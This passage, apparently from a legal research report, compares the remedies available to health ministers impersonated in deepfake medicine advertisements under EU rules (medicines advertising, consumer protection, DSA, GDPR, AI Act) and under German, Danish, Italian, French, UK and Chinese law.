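Fewer of these remedies apply if the deepfake shows a foreign health minister. Section 912 and the HHS penalty do not apply, and the FTC's impersonation rule may not. The FDA can still act if the pills reach American buyers. The minister can sue Meta in California, as Forrest did, and would face the same question about what Meta's tools contributed. Foreign governments that hold copyright in their recordings could also send a takedown notice under American copyright law, an option HHS lacks.

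## What remedies does European Union law offer?

The European Union (EU) has no specific law against impersonating a health minister, but the advertisement in the test case breaks several older rules on selling medicines and misleading consumers. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to process reports of illegal content from anyone. Other laws determine what content is illegal, so an official who wants the advertisement removed should first identify a rule it breaks.

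Some of these rules are regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member countries. Others are directives, which each country has to write into its own law, so a complainant would cite the national law.

### The ban on recommending medicines

Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a product is a medicine if its seller presents it as treating or preventing disease, even if it contains only starch. Article 87 requires every member country to ban advertising for medicines that have no marketing authorisation. The seller of an unapproved blood-pressure pill therefore breaks the law by advertising it in a video, whoever appears in that video.

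Article 90 also covers approved medicines. Advertising to the public may not refer to a recommendation by scientists, health professionals or other people whose celebrity could encourage consumption. A health minister who is not a health professional would probably fall into the last group. A manufacturer that paid a real minister to praise an approved painkiller would break the same rule. The ban probably covers invented doctors, because it applies to any advertisement that refers to such a recommendation, whether or not the doctor exists.

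Affiliates may also be liable. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Damgaard* (2009) that information from an independent third party can count as medicines advertising. The case concerned a Danish journalist who had written about a rosehip powder as a remedy for joint pain.

National courts or authorities must be able to stop such advertising without proof of loss, intention or negligence. Countries may also let them order a corrective statement, which would help a ministry whose advice the fake contradicted. Anyone who has a legitimate interest under national law can start a case. The main weakness is that an anonymous seller on another continent can ignore the order, so the ban is most useful as grounds for a complaint to the platform.

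### Supplements and claims of official approval

The limit on food advertising is narrower. Regulation 1924/2006 prohibits health claims that refer to recommendations by individual doctors or health professionals, but it does not mention celebrities. If the seller markets the product as a food supplement, an advertisement with a health claim that cites a fake recommendation from a chief medical officer who is a doctor breaks this rule, while one that cites a minister who is a lawyer may not.

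The seller can still make few health claims. Another food regulation forbids any suggestion that a food prevents, treats or cures a disease, and a seller who makes one risks having the product treated as a medicine. Milder claims need EU approval. The seller of a supplement with enough potassium may say that potassium helps maintain normal blood pressure, for example, but may not promise that the supplement will replace a patient's tablets.

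Directive 2005/29/EC, on unfair commercial practices, comes closest to a ban on impersonating a health authority. Its first annex lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances, so a regulator does not have to show that they influenced anyone. These include falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product, and falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness.

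The first of these applies to an advertisement that carries only a ministry's logo and the words "ministry approved". It probably also covers the deepfake of a serving minister, because viewers would take the recommendation as the ministry's, although a seller could argue that a minister is a person, not a body. A former minister's endorsement would usually fall under the directive's general ban on misleading practices. The regulator would then have to show that the advertisement was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, which should not be hard when the endorsement is the whole advertisement.

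Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have been entitled to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many buyers at once, which is more practical than a separate case for each purchase.

### Reporting the advertisement

Anyone can report illegal content under the DSA, with or without an account on the platform. The notice must include the content's web address, the reason it is illegal, and the sender's name and email address. A sufficiently clear notice counts as giving the platform knowledge of the content, so the platform can lose its hosting protection if it then fails to act quickly.

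The notice has this effect only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The medicines ban is therefore a better basis for the complaint than defamation. A moderator can check the pill against a public register in a few minutes, but would struggle to judge whether the video damaged the minister's reputation.

Before sending the notice, the minister's office should save a copy of the advertisement and the advertiser's name. The DSA requires very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to keep a searchable archive of advertisements until a year after they last ran. The archive shows the advertisement, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. But once a platform removes an advertisement as illegal, the content and the names of the advertiser and payer no longer have to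 appear there, so a successful complaint can remove public evidence that the office needs to pursue the seller. Officials can also use the archive to find advertisements that the platform would never show them, but they have to search by name or keyword, and a forger can leave the minister's name out of the text.

A ministry that expects repeated fakes can apply to become a trusted flagger, an organisation whose reports platforms must handle with priority. The Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator each country appoints to enforce the DSA, grants this status to organisations with relevant expertise, but not to individuals. The platform still decides whether to remove the content, which offers some protection if a government uses its priority to report critics.

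If the platform refuses, the official has six months to appeal internally, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone. The official can then go to an independent dispute body at little or no cost, but its decision does not bind the platform. The official can also complain to the Digital Services Coordinator. A court or drug regulator, if national law gives it the power, can order the platform to remove the content or provide information about the advertiser.

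A court order can cover more than a notice, which normally covers only the items it lists. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice ruled that national courts may order a platform to remove identical posts, and equivalent ones that it can recognise without making its own legal assessment. A German court has since applied similar reasoning to deepfake advertisements featuring the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen.

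A claimant can also argue that the platform never had hosting protection for the advertisement. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a platform loses the protection if it plays an active role, for example by promoting offers or improving their presentation. Meta's advertising tools can do both. However, in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the court did not consider automatic indexing and recommendations enough in themselves. The argument would be stronger if Meta's software had rewritten the advertisement, as users alleged in the American case *Bouck v. Meta*.

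### The Commission's cases against Meta

Very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable measures to reduce them, which can include labelling deepfakes prominently. The risks listed in the DSA include the spread of illegal content and harm to public health. The European Commission enforces these duties, so an official can supply evidence but cannot demand a fine.

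Meta now faces preliminary findings on how users report content and on how it handles scam advertisements. In October 2025 the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users, in the reporting process, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* adds that the appeal forms did not let users explain why they disagreed. An official whose complaint depends on a drug register would need to explain that in an appeal.

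The preliminary findings of 3 December 2026 come from an investigation that the Commission opened in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how scammers use AI to impersonate public figures, although the risk had stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual assessments. It also criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk.

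The Commission wants Meta to check advertisers better, train its reviewers, exchange warnings with banks and let users report many advertisements at once. These measures would help an impersonated health minister, but the Commission's examples concern fake investments, and it describes the harm as financial loss. Health ministries that want it to consider patients who stop their medication could document such cases for their national coordinators, since complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators formed part of the evidence against Meta.

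Meta can inspect the Commission's file before it replies, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of roughly $160 billion, the maximum would be just under $10 billion, less than the $16 billion Meta internally projected it would earn from scams and banned goods that year. Actual fines have been much smaller. PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach* lists €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping platform Temu in May 2026.

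### Data protection and the Russmedia judgment

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a serving or former official who is impersonated can demand erasure of their personal data and sue for damages. These damages can cover distress, and the official does not have to prove that the harm was serious.

The Court of Justice weakened the defence that a platform only hosts an advertisement in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. The case began in August 2018, when an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace site claiming that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

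A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000. A higher court reversed the decision because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, and the next court asked the Court of Justice of the EU for guidance. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, so it shared legal responsibility for how the data was used. Before publication, Russmedia should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It also had to try to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. The legal protection for hosts did not exempt it from any of these duties.

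Sensitive data under the GDPR includes information about a person's health, sex life or political opinions, but a face in a video is not sensitive just because viewers recognise it. A deepfake in which the minister says only "I recommend this pill" therefore probably falls outside the duty to check advertisements before publication. The duty should apply, however, if the fake minister claims to be a patient, as the deepfake of New Zealand's Ayesha Verrall did when it described 15 years of high blood pressure. That is information about her health, and its falsity should not matter, because the woman in *Russmedia* also said the advertisement about her was untrue.

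Lawyers disagree about how much further the judgment reaches. An analysis on LexBlog cautions against reading it broadly because the case involved a marketplace, sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. Fritz and Pfleger (2025) think it could affect any platform that earns money by spreading users' content containing personal data. The law professor Lorna Woods, in *Image rights and false claims* (2025), treats it as a case about the use of someone's image without consent, which is also what officials shown in deepfakes object to.

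The narrow reading is more convincing for checks before publication, because the court tied them to sensitive data. But its reasoning on responsibility does not depend on the data being sensitive. Processing ordinary personal data also requires a legal basis and accuracy, and a fabricated endorsement has neither. Meta also does more with an advertisement than Russmedia did, since it chooses the audience. A minister could therefore argue that Meta is responsible for the deepfake under the GDPR and cannot rely on hosting protection. The law firm Reed Smith concludes that the DSA's exemptions, which replaced the ones in the case, do not displace GDPR duties either. If the argument succeeds, the minister could recover the full damages from Meta without finding the advertiser, because joint controllers responsible for the same harm are each liable for all of it. The Court of Justice has not yet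 settled this for a paid deepfake without sensitive data.

### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, except in private, non-professional use. For satire and art, the disclosure need not spoil the work. These duties also apply to users outside the EU if people inside it see the results.

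Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed most of the rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 but left Article 50 largely untouched. Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*, the makers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, but people who make deepfakes got no extra time. Both duties now apply in full. The Commission has published guidelines, and Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that companies can also follow a voluntary code on marking.

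The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Transparency Obligations under Art. 50 EU AI Act*. A fraudster will still ignore the rule, because the advertisement sells pills only if viewers believe the minister is speaking. A seller who already breaks medicines law and hides behind a disposable website also has little reason to fear another penalty.

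Requiring developers to mark what their generators produce is more promising because it does not depend on the fraudster's honesty. Platforms could check every advertisement for these marks before accepting it, but a forger can use a generator whose developer ignores the rule or alter the video until the mark disappears.

Article 50 also does not fully cover some kinds of impersonation. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An invented doctor resembles nobody in particular, so the duty to disclose may not apply, although the generator must still mark the video. The Act also does not cover a ministry logo that a forger copied without AI.

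### Payment rules that will not reach most buyers

A buyer's bank may be easier to reach than the seller. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on a Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* presented it as a way to make platforms share the cost of fraud. It is not yet law. Governments approved the text unanimously on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) dates the final vote to 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028.

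The Council of the EU's *Provisional Agreement Resulting from Interinstitutional Negotiations* (2026) makes platforms liable only in narrow circumstances. Under this text, a bank must refund a customer whom a fraudster tricked by posing as that bank. If the fraud began with illegal content on a platform that had lost its hosting protection, for example by ignoring a notice, the platform must compensate the bank. The same applies to payments that the customer never authorised. Someone who knowingly pays for a worthless pill because a fake health minister recommended it fits neither case, so the platform is not liable under these rules.

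Under another provision, the buyer would not bear the loss if the bank had objective reasons to suspect that the payment was fraudulent and let it through. Several earlier complaints about the same seller might give the bank such reasons, but an ordinary purchase of a useless product may not count as payment fraud.

The buyer is better protected if the pill seller uses their card details for further payments. Those payments are unauthorised, and current law already requires the bank to refund them by the end of the next business day. In October 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) that a Polish bank could not delay refunding a customer who had lost about €700, even though it thought she had been grossly negligent in entering her login details on a fake site. A bank must pay first and seek the money back from the customer later. The new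 regulation would weaken that protection, because a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigated.

The regulation will also require very large platforms to ask anyone advertising financial services for proof of authorisation, and to refuse those who don't provide it. It sets no such duty for medicines, although a platform could check a pill against drug regulators' registers in much the same way. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, criticises the rules for giving platforms weaker duties than banks to cooperate against fraud, even though platforms could stop a scam before anyone pays.

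### Applying the law to the variants

| Law | Test case | Left office | Logo only | Vaccine warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advertising unapproved medicines | Applies | Applies | Applies | No product |
| Ban on recommendations (Directive 2001/83/EC, Article 90) | Applies | Applies if the person is a health professional or still well known | Doubtful, since no person recommends the pill | Does not promote a medicine |
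| Ban on false official endorsement (Directive 2005/29/EC) | Probably applies | Only if the advertisement implies the ministry's support | Applies | No trader selling anything |
| GDPR | Applies | Applies | No personal data | Applies |
| AI Act disclosure | Applies | Applies | Doubtful, and only if the maker used AI | Applies unless the maker acted privately |
| Notice under the DSA | Available | Available | Available | Available if another law makes the video illegal |
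| New payment rules | Ordinary purchase probably not covered | Ordinary purchase probably not covered | Ordinary purchase probably not covered | No payment |

The minister can rely on the GDPR, and perhaps on national likeness or criminal law, to challenge the vaccine warning. The ministry has no such personal claim, and the false statement about the vaccine may itself be lawful.

The DSA's rules on systemic risk partly fill this gap, because they cover harm to public health even when the content is legal. The Commission could ask whether a platform's recommendations had spread the fake and whether the platform should have labelled it. In a serious public health emergency, the Commission can require very large platforms to take special measures for up to three months, if the board of national regulators recommends it. But these powers apply to the platform's systems and do not entitle the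 ministry to have a particular video removed.

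## How do individual European countries protect an official's face and voice?

Apart from data protection, European Union law gives people no general right over their own face and voice. An official who is impersonated therefore depends largely on national law. Germany has a strong, long-established right to one's own image, which its courts have begun to enforce against platforms. Italy and France punish people who publish deceptive deepfakes, and Denmark has drafted a new right over a person's likeness. The United Kingdom, which has left the EU, has no general likeness right and relies on a mixture of other laws.

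### Germany's image right

Since 1907, German law has required a person's consent to publish their picture. An exception for images of contemporary history lets newspapers print photographs of a health minister without asking, but it rarely covers advertising. Schebitz (2026), in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*, lists other rights a claimant can add, including the right to one's name, and explains that these rights support claims for an injunction and damages.

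Germany's 1907 law covers pictures, so German courts protect voices through a general right of personality that they derived from the constitution. In August 2025 a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to a dubbing actor after a YouTuber used an AI imitation of his voice in videos that promoted an online shop.

German courts can also make an advertiser pay the usual fee for an appearance, even to someone who would never have agreed to appear. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, accepted this in 2006, in a case brought by Oskar Lafontaine, a former finance minister. The car rental company Sixt had used his photograph, crossed out, in an advertisement that joked about his resignation. Lafontaine lost because the advertisement was satire about a political event and did not suggest that he recommended the company. A seller who fakes a minister praising a pill could not use that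 defence. If the seller can be found, a serving minister could therefore claim the fee, even though ethics rules would have forbidden the minister to earn it by appearing.

### The Hirschhausen judgment

Eckart von Hirschhausen's case against Meta is the closest German precedent for the test case, although he holds no public office. A deepfake advertisement showed him promoting a weight-loss product, and Meta removed it after he complained. An almost identical video soon appeared, which Meta deleted only after he complained again, according to heise online's *Doctor wins in court*. In November 2024, the Frankfurt regional court refused his request for an urgent injunction.

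On 4 March 2025 the Frankfurt appeal court partly reversed that decision (case 16 W 10/25). MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video* explains why the two videos led to different results. Von Hirschhausen's claim over the first video failed because Meta had not known about it before his notice and had no duty to screen uploads in advance. His claim over the second succeeded because by then Meta knew of a specific and obvious infringement, so it should have searched for equivalent videos and blocked them without another notice.

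According to SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented him, the court regards a copy as equivalent if the text and picture are the same, even if it has a different resolution, crop, colour filter or frame, altered typographic characters, or an added caption that does not change the meaning. A seller therefore cannot get around a notice by cropping the video. But a seller can cheaply generate a new clip with another script and product name, which may well fall outside the definition.

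SKW Schwarz also says that people in von Hirschhausen's position can now claim damages from platforms. The appeal court did not rule on damages, because he had asked only for an injunction. Its ruling was final, so the Federal Court of Justice never reviewed it.

### How far must a platform search?

The Frankfurt judges were following their own earlier ruling for Renate Künast, a Green politician and former agriculture minister. Since 2015, Facebook users have circulated her picture with an invented quotation about Germans having to learn Turkish. The posts did not require AI, but they raise the same legal question. Unternehmen-Heute's *Rechtsstreit zwischen Künast und Facebook* reports that a regional court ordered Meta in April 2022 to pay Künast €10,000 and to find and delete every version without her having to supply each web address. In January 2024 the appeal court upheld most of the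 order but cancelled the payment.

Meta said software alone could not make these comparisons and it would need human moderators. It also argued that an order to remove content "similar in essence" was too vague, and that filtering on this scale could delete lawful posts, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database on European media law. The last objection has some force, because a filter may not distinguish a post containing a fake quotation from a fact-check that repeats the quotation to correct it.

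On 27 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case and referred questions on six points to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked whether a social network like Facebook qualifies for hosting protection, and whether it must check similar posts by hand or only automatically. Künast told the German judges that a private person could not hire 30 people to search the world for such posts (Nicolaus, 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*). If the EU court requires only automatic checks, platforms would probably still have to catch a cropped copy of the fake minister, but a reworded version might need a new notice.

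### Liability without a notice

In September 2026 another Frankfurt ruling went further. It concerned fake investment advertisements that used the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a German personal finance company, and pictures of its founder, Thomas Kehl. The company reported more than 1,000 advertisements from over 300 accounts, and Kehl said one victim had lost about €50,000 (Scheibchen, 2026, *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher*). Meta took up to 62 days to delete some of the advertisements (Wannenmacher, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung*).

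Meta argued that it had not known about the advertisements. The regional court found that Meta runs the auction that decides which advertisement appears, when and where, and that its algorithms select what users see. In the court's view, this gives Meta control over the content, so it cannot claim hosting protection. The court contrasted Meta with Mastodon and Bluesky, which in their basic form show posts chronologically.

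The judges relied on the EU Court of Justice's decision of 16 June 2026 about Coyote System, a French navigation app that passes on drivers' reports of traffic checks. According to Wannenmacher, the court held that a company controls content if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order that content spreads. This is stricter than *YouTube and Cyando*, where the court had not considered automatic recommendations enough in themselves. The Coyote decision interpreted the directive that preceded the Digital Services Act, but the two laws protect hosts in very similar terms.

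The Frankfurt court ordered Meta to stop running the fake advertisements, disclose which ones appeared and how much it earned from them, and pay for damage caused by equivalent ones in future. Breaking the ban could cost up to €250,000. The court's summary mentions only the logo, the name and the pictures. However, the court's reasoning does not depend on how the scammers made their material, so it would apply equally to a deepfake of a minister.

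The ruling is not final, and ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) reported that Meta was considering legal steps. Six weeks later, the Federal Court of Justice asked about Facebook's hosting protection, so it evidently did not consider the matter settled.

### A ministry's right to its name

A German ministry may be able to act against a deepfake even though it has no face of its own to protect. *Berlin District Court grants injunction against distribution of deepfake video* (Engleitner, 2024) describes how the federal government obtained an injunction in February 2024 over a deepfake of Olaf Scholz, then the chancellor. The Centre for Political Beauty, a group of artists, had put a cloned voice over a genuine address so that Scholz appeared to discuss banning the far-right party AfD. The group deleted the video at the government's request, then published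 a second version that displayed the group's name and had background music.

The Berlin court based its decision on the right to a name, which it held applies to authorities as well as people. It left open whether the videos were art, because satire has to be recognisable and viewers would have taken both versions for an official address despite the group's name, the music and the badly matched lips.

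This is the most useful German precedent for the vaccine warning, which is not an advertisement. The same reasoning should help when an advertisement shows only the ministry's name and logo. But it was an urgent decision by a lower court on limited evidence, against a group that the government could easily find. The court also reasoned that trust in the government's public relations deserves protection, and another government could stretch that argument to cover critics whom nobody would mistake for a minister.

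In Germany, publishing a person's picture without consent is already a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison. In July 2025 the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, proposed a specific offence of violating someone's personality right with a deepfake. It would carry up to two years in prison, or five if the deepfake was made available to the public.

### Denmark's draft right

Denmark's culture minister announced plans for a law against deepfakes in April 2025, and the government opened a public consultation on 7 July, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The draft would amend the Copyright Act to ban publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's face, voice or other characteristics without their consent. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death.

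The bill was still a draft on 1 June 2026, a month before its intended start date, according to IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service on intellectual property. An official who wants to rely on it will need to check that parliament has passed it and that it has taken effect.

Its main purpose is to make an imitation illegal in itself, so that the person shown can report it under the Digital Services Act. A minister would not have to prove that the pill was unapproved or that the video had damaged anyone's reputation. A former minister could send the same notice, and it could also be used against the vaccine warning. The protection would not cover a copied ministry logo.

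The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. A convincing "parody" in which the minister tells parents that a vaccine kills could therefore lose the exemption. But a moderator would have to judge how dangerous the falsehood was, which is harder than checking whether the minister consented. Spain's government also approved a draft law on AI imitations in January 2026.

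### Italy's deepfake offence

Italy's AI law, Law 132/2025, took effect on 10 October 2025 and added Article 612-quater to the Criminal Code. The article sets a prison term of one to five years for anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by distributing, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified or altered with AI that could deceive people about their authenticity.

The victim normally has to file a complaint, usually within three months of learning of the offence. Prosecutors can act without one if the offender targeted a public authority because of their official functions. A serving health minister shown in a fake advertisement plausibly meets that condition, but a former minister would have a weaker argument and might have to file a complaint personally.

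The article has no separate exception for satire, but an obvious parody deceives nobody and so falls outside the offence. The constitution's protection of expression also applies. The harm requirement could cause more difficulty. A minister shown promoting a useless pill can cite damage to their reputation, but a clone that gives sound advice may harm nobody. An advertisement that uses only a logo also fits the offence poorly.

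The same law also allows heavier sentences for other crimes, such as fraud, if the offender used AI in an insidious way. The offence has existed for little more than a year, so the higher courts have had little time to interpret it, and whether it works against an anonymous seller is unproven.

In a civil case, the minister can rely on Italy's older image rights and ask for an urgent order. Italian copyright law allows others to reproduce a person's portrait without consent when the person's fame or public office justifies it, but that exception is for informing the public and does not cover false endorsements.

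### France's Article 226-8

France has long punished people who publish a montage of someone's words or image without consent. A law of 21 May 2024 extended this offence, in Article 226-8 of the Criminal Code, to algorithm-generated visual or audio content that represents a person's image or words. Publishing such content without the person's consent is an offence unless it is obvious or expressly stated that an algorithm generated it. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, or two years and €45,000 if the content is published online.

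Prosecutors do not have to prove harm or a motive to make money, so the offence covers the test case, the former minister, the vaccine warning and even a clone that gives accurate advice. Satire is lawful if the viewer can see that it is fake or if the maker says so, whether or not the joke has any merit. The weakness is that a small label might satisfy the wording, although a seller who added one to a fake minister would still break the rules on medicines advertising.

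The offence covers only people, so it does not protect a ministry's logo. The best-known related offence is in a separate article on sexual deepfakes. Paris prosecutors searched the French offices of X in February 2026 in an investigation that partly concerned sexual images made with Grok, the platform's chatbot. The investigation shows that French prosecutors are willing to pursue a platform, but it is not a precedent for a case about a health advertisement.

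French civil law gives everyone a right to respect for their private life, which courts have extended to the use of a person's image. A judge can use an accelerated procedure to order a platform, or anyone else able to stop online harm, to do so.

### The United Kingdom

A person in the UK who wants to stop a false endorsement usually has to sue for passing off. In one precedent, *Irvine v Talksport*, the racing driver Eddie Irvine sued over a leaflet that the radio station Talksport sent out in 1999. Talksport had altered a photograph of him, replacing the mobile phone in his hand with a radio. In 2003 the Court of Appeal set his damages at £25,000, based on what he would have charged for an endorsement. The altered photograph resembles a crude deepfake, but Irvine, unlike a health minister, sold endorsements.

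Medicines law suits the test case better. Like EU law, the UK's Human Medicines Regulations 2012 ban advertisements for unapproved medicines and recommendations by health professionals or celebrities. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these bans, and offenders can face up to two years in prison. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine traders directly for unfair practices, up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. These practices include false claims of official endorsement, so the power covers the logo-only variant.

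The Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulatory body, cannot fine anyone, but it runs a free alert system through which the public can report scam advertisements. It sends confirmed cases to the participating platforms, which can remove the advertisement and block the advertiser even if the scam has not yet reached them. This is probably the quickest British route for the test case, though it depends on the platforms' cooperation.

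Fraud by false representation carries up to ten years in prison, and English courts can hear a case against a seller abroad if the victim's loss occurred in England. The false communication offence, in force since 31 January 2024, might cover the vaccine warning, but it applies to acts committed abroad only if the sender normally lives in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or is a company registered there. In August 2024 a court jailed a man for three months for falsely claiming, in a TikTok livestream, that rioters were chasing him.

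The official can also complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and can sue for distress. UK courts may take the Russmedia judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

Platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act 2023 depend on whether the seller paid for the video to appear. For ordinary posts, platforms have had to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including fraud, since March 2025. These duties could cover the re-voiced videos of David Taylor-Robinson on TikTok. Separate duties in the Act require the largest services to prevent users from seeing paid fraudulent advertisements and to remove them swiftly. Those duties depend on codes that Ofcom, the communications regulator, has scheduled for 2027 at the earliest, so they do not yet cover the paid advertisement in the test case.

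Martin Lewis, a consumer finance journalist, showed what a well-known claimant can achieve without such duties. In 2018 he sued Facebook for defamation over scam advertisements that used his face, a financial risk few civil servants could take. He dropped the case in January 2019 after Facebook agreed to give £3 million to the charity Citizens Advice and to create a tool for reporting scam advertisements in the UK.

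The UK government asked in a December 2024 consultation whether people needed a new personality right against digital replicas. Its March 2026 report on copyright and AI left the question open.

### The countries compared

In Germany, Denmark, Italy and France, anyone can also send the platform a notice under the Digital Services Act. The table shows what national law adds for a serving minister in the test case.

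| Country | Speed | Cost | Who may apply | Does one notice cover copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Urgent injunction; von Hirschhausen's appeal took about three months | Legal fees, mostly recoverable from the loser | The minister; the ministry to protect its name | Yes for equivalent copies, subject to the Künast referral |
| Denmark (draft in June 2026) | Depends on the platform's response | Free to report | The minister | Not established |
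| Italy | Urgent civil order; criminal cases are slow | Free to file a criminal complaint | The minister; prosecutors may start a case themselves | No specific rule |
| France | Accelerated civil order; criminal cases are slow | Free to file a criminal complaint | The minister | No specific rule |
| United Kingdom | Scam alert is quick; lawsuits are slow | Alert is free; lawsuits are expensive | Anyone for an alert; the minister for a lawsuit | No, though an alert can reach several platforms |

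German law is the most useful against repeated copies, but the minister has to act promptly, because courts may refuse an urgent injunction after a delay of more than a month or two. Italian law is the most useful for an official who does not want to sue. If investigators in either country identify a suspect elsewhere in the EU, they can seek a European arrest warrant.

Officials cannot choose to sue in whichever country's law favours them most. In *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), a case about an Estonian company on a Swedish blacklist, the EU's Court of Justice held that a claimant who wants false information removed from the internet must sue where the defendant is based or where the claimant's main interests lie. A health minister's main interests almost always lie in the minister's own country. A Danish minister who wanted Meta to search for copies would therefore have to persuade a Danish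 court to follow the Frankfurt judges.

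## What remedies exist in China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan?

China and Taiwan impose more duties before an advertisement appears than Europe does, and their regulators can fine a seller or platform without waiting for the person shown to sue. In Europe, an official usually has to find the fake, complain, and wait for a platform or court to act. South Korea is moving towards the Chinese and Taiwanese approach. Japan and Hong Kong rely mainly on older medicines law, which covers the test case better than might be expected.

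### China's ban on officials in advertisements

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, gives people a right over their portrait, meaning any image by which others can recognise them. Article 1019 forbids forging a portrait with information technology, and Article 1023 extends the portrait rules to the voice. The claimant does not have to show that the forger wanted to make money, so the code covers a fake vaccine warning as well as a fake advertisement. Before trial, a court can order the forger to stop. A platform that ignores a notice of the forgery shares liability for any further harm.

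The Beijing Internet Court published eight model AI cases in September 2025. According to *China TMT* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird, the cases confirm that the law protects an AI-processed voice if listeners can still identify the speaker. They also hold a provider liable if its algorithms play a substantial part in generating unlawful content. A minister could use that reasoning against a platform whose advertising tools helped write the fake endorsement.

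China's state broadcaster, CCTV, found that people whose images were used without permission by AI users typically received less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) in damages, according to *Deepfakes Are Turning Celebrity Images into Scams; It's Time to Fight Back* (Wang, 2025).

The Advertising Law is more useful in the test case. Article 9 bans advertisements that use the name or image of a state body or its staff, with a fine of 200,000 to 1 million yuan. The ban applies even if a serving minister's endorsement is genuine, or if the advertisement shows only the ministry's name. It protects a former minister only if the advertisement presents them as still in office.

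Article 16 of China's Advertising Law bans endorsers from advertisements for medicines, medical devices and medical treatment. The ban applies to real endorsements too. In a 2023 notice of model cases, *福建省市场监管局关于发布2023年第一批虚假违法广告典型案例的通告*, the Fujian Administration for Market Regulation reported fining a dental clinic 27,000 yuan for hiring an internet celebrity to promote teeth straightening. Medicine advertisements also need approval before they run, and advertisements for unapproved pills cannot get it.

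Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated faces, voices and videos to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers if they find it or detect other signs of AI. After fakes of the actress Wen Zhengrong appeared in several sales livestreams at once, *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control* (Jiang, 2025) described how some merchants put the visible label in an obscure corner or cover it up. Wen's team reported about 50 impersonating accounts in one day, and some came back in new forms.

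TechNode (2026) reported in February that a campaign against unlabelled AI content had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The violations included impersonating public figures, but the totals do not show how many fakes involved health or officials.

### The 200,000 yuan fine in Beijing

The best Chinese model for a health official's complaint is the case of Li Zimeng, a CCTV news anchor. A company in Beijing used AI to alter videos of her, added its own script and posted the results on its video account to sell fish oil sweets. The advertisements claimed that the sweets, an ordinary food, could treat disease. Consumers complained, and in June 2025 the market regulator in the city's Haidian district took up the case, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents.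 The regulator fined the company 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) in what Beijing officials described as the city's first case of its kind.

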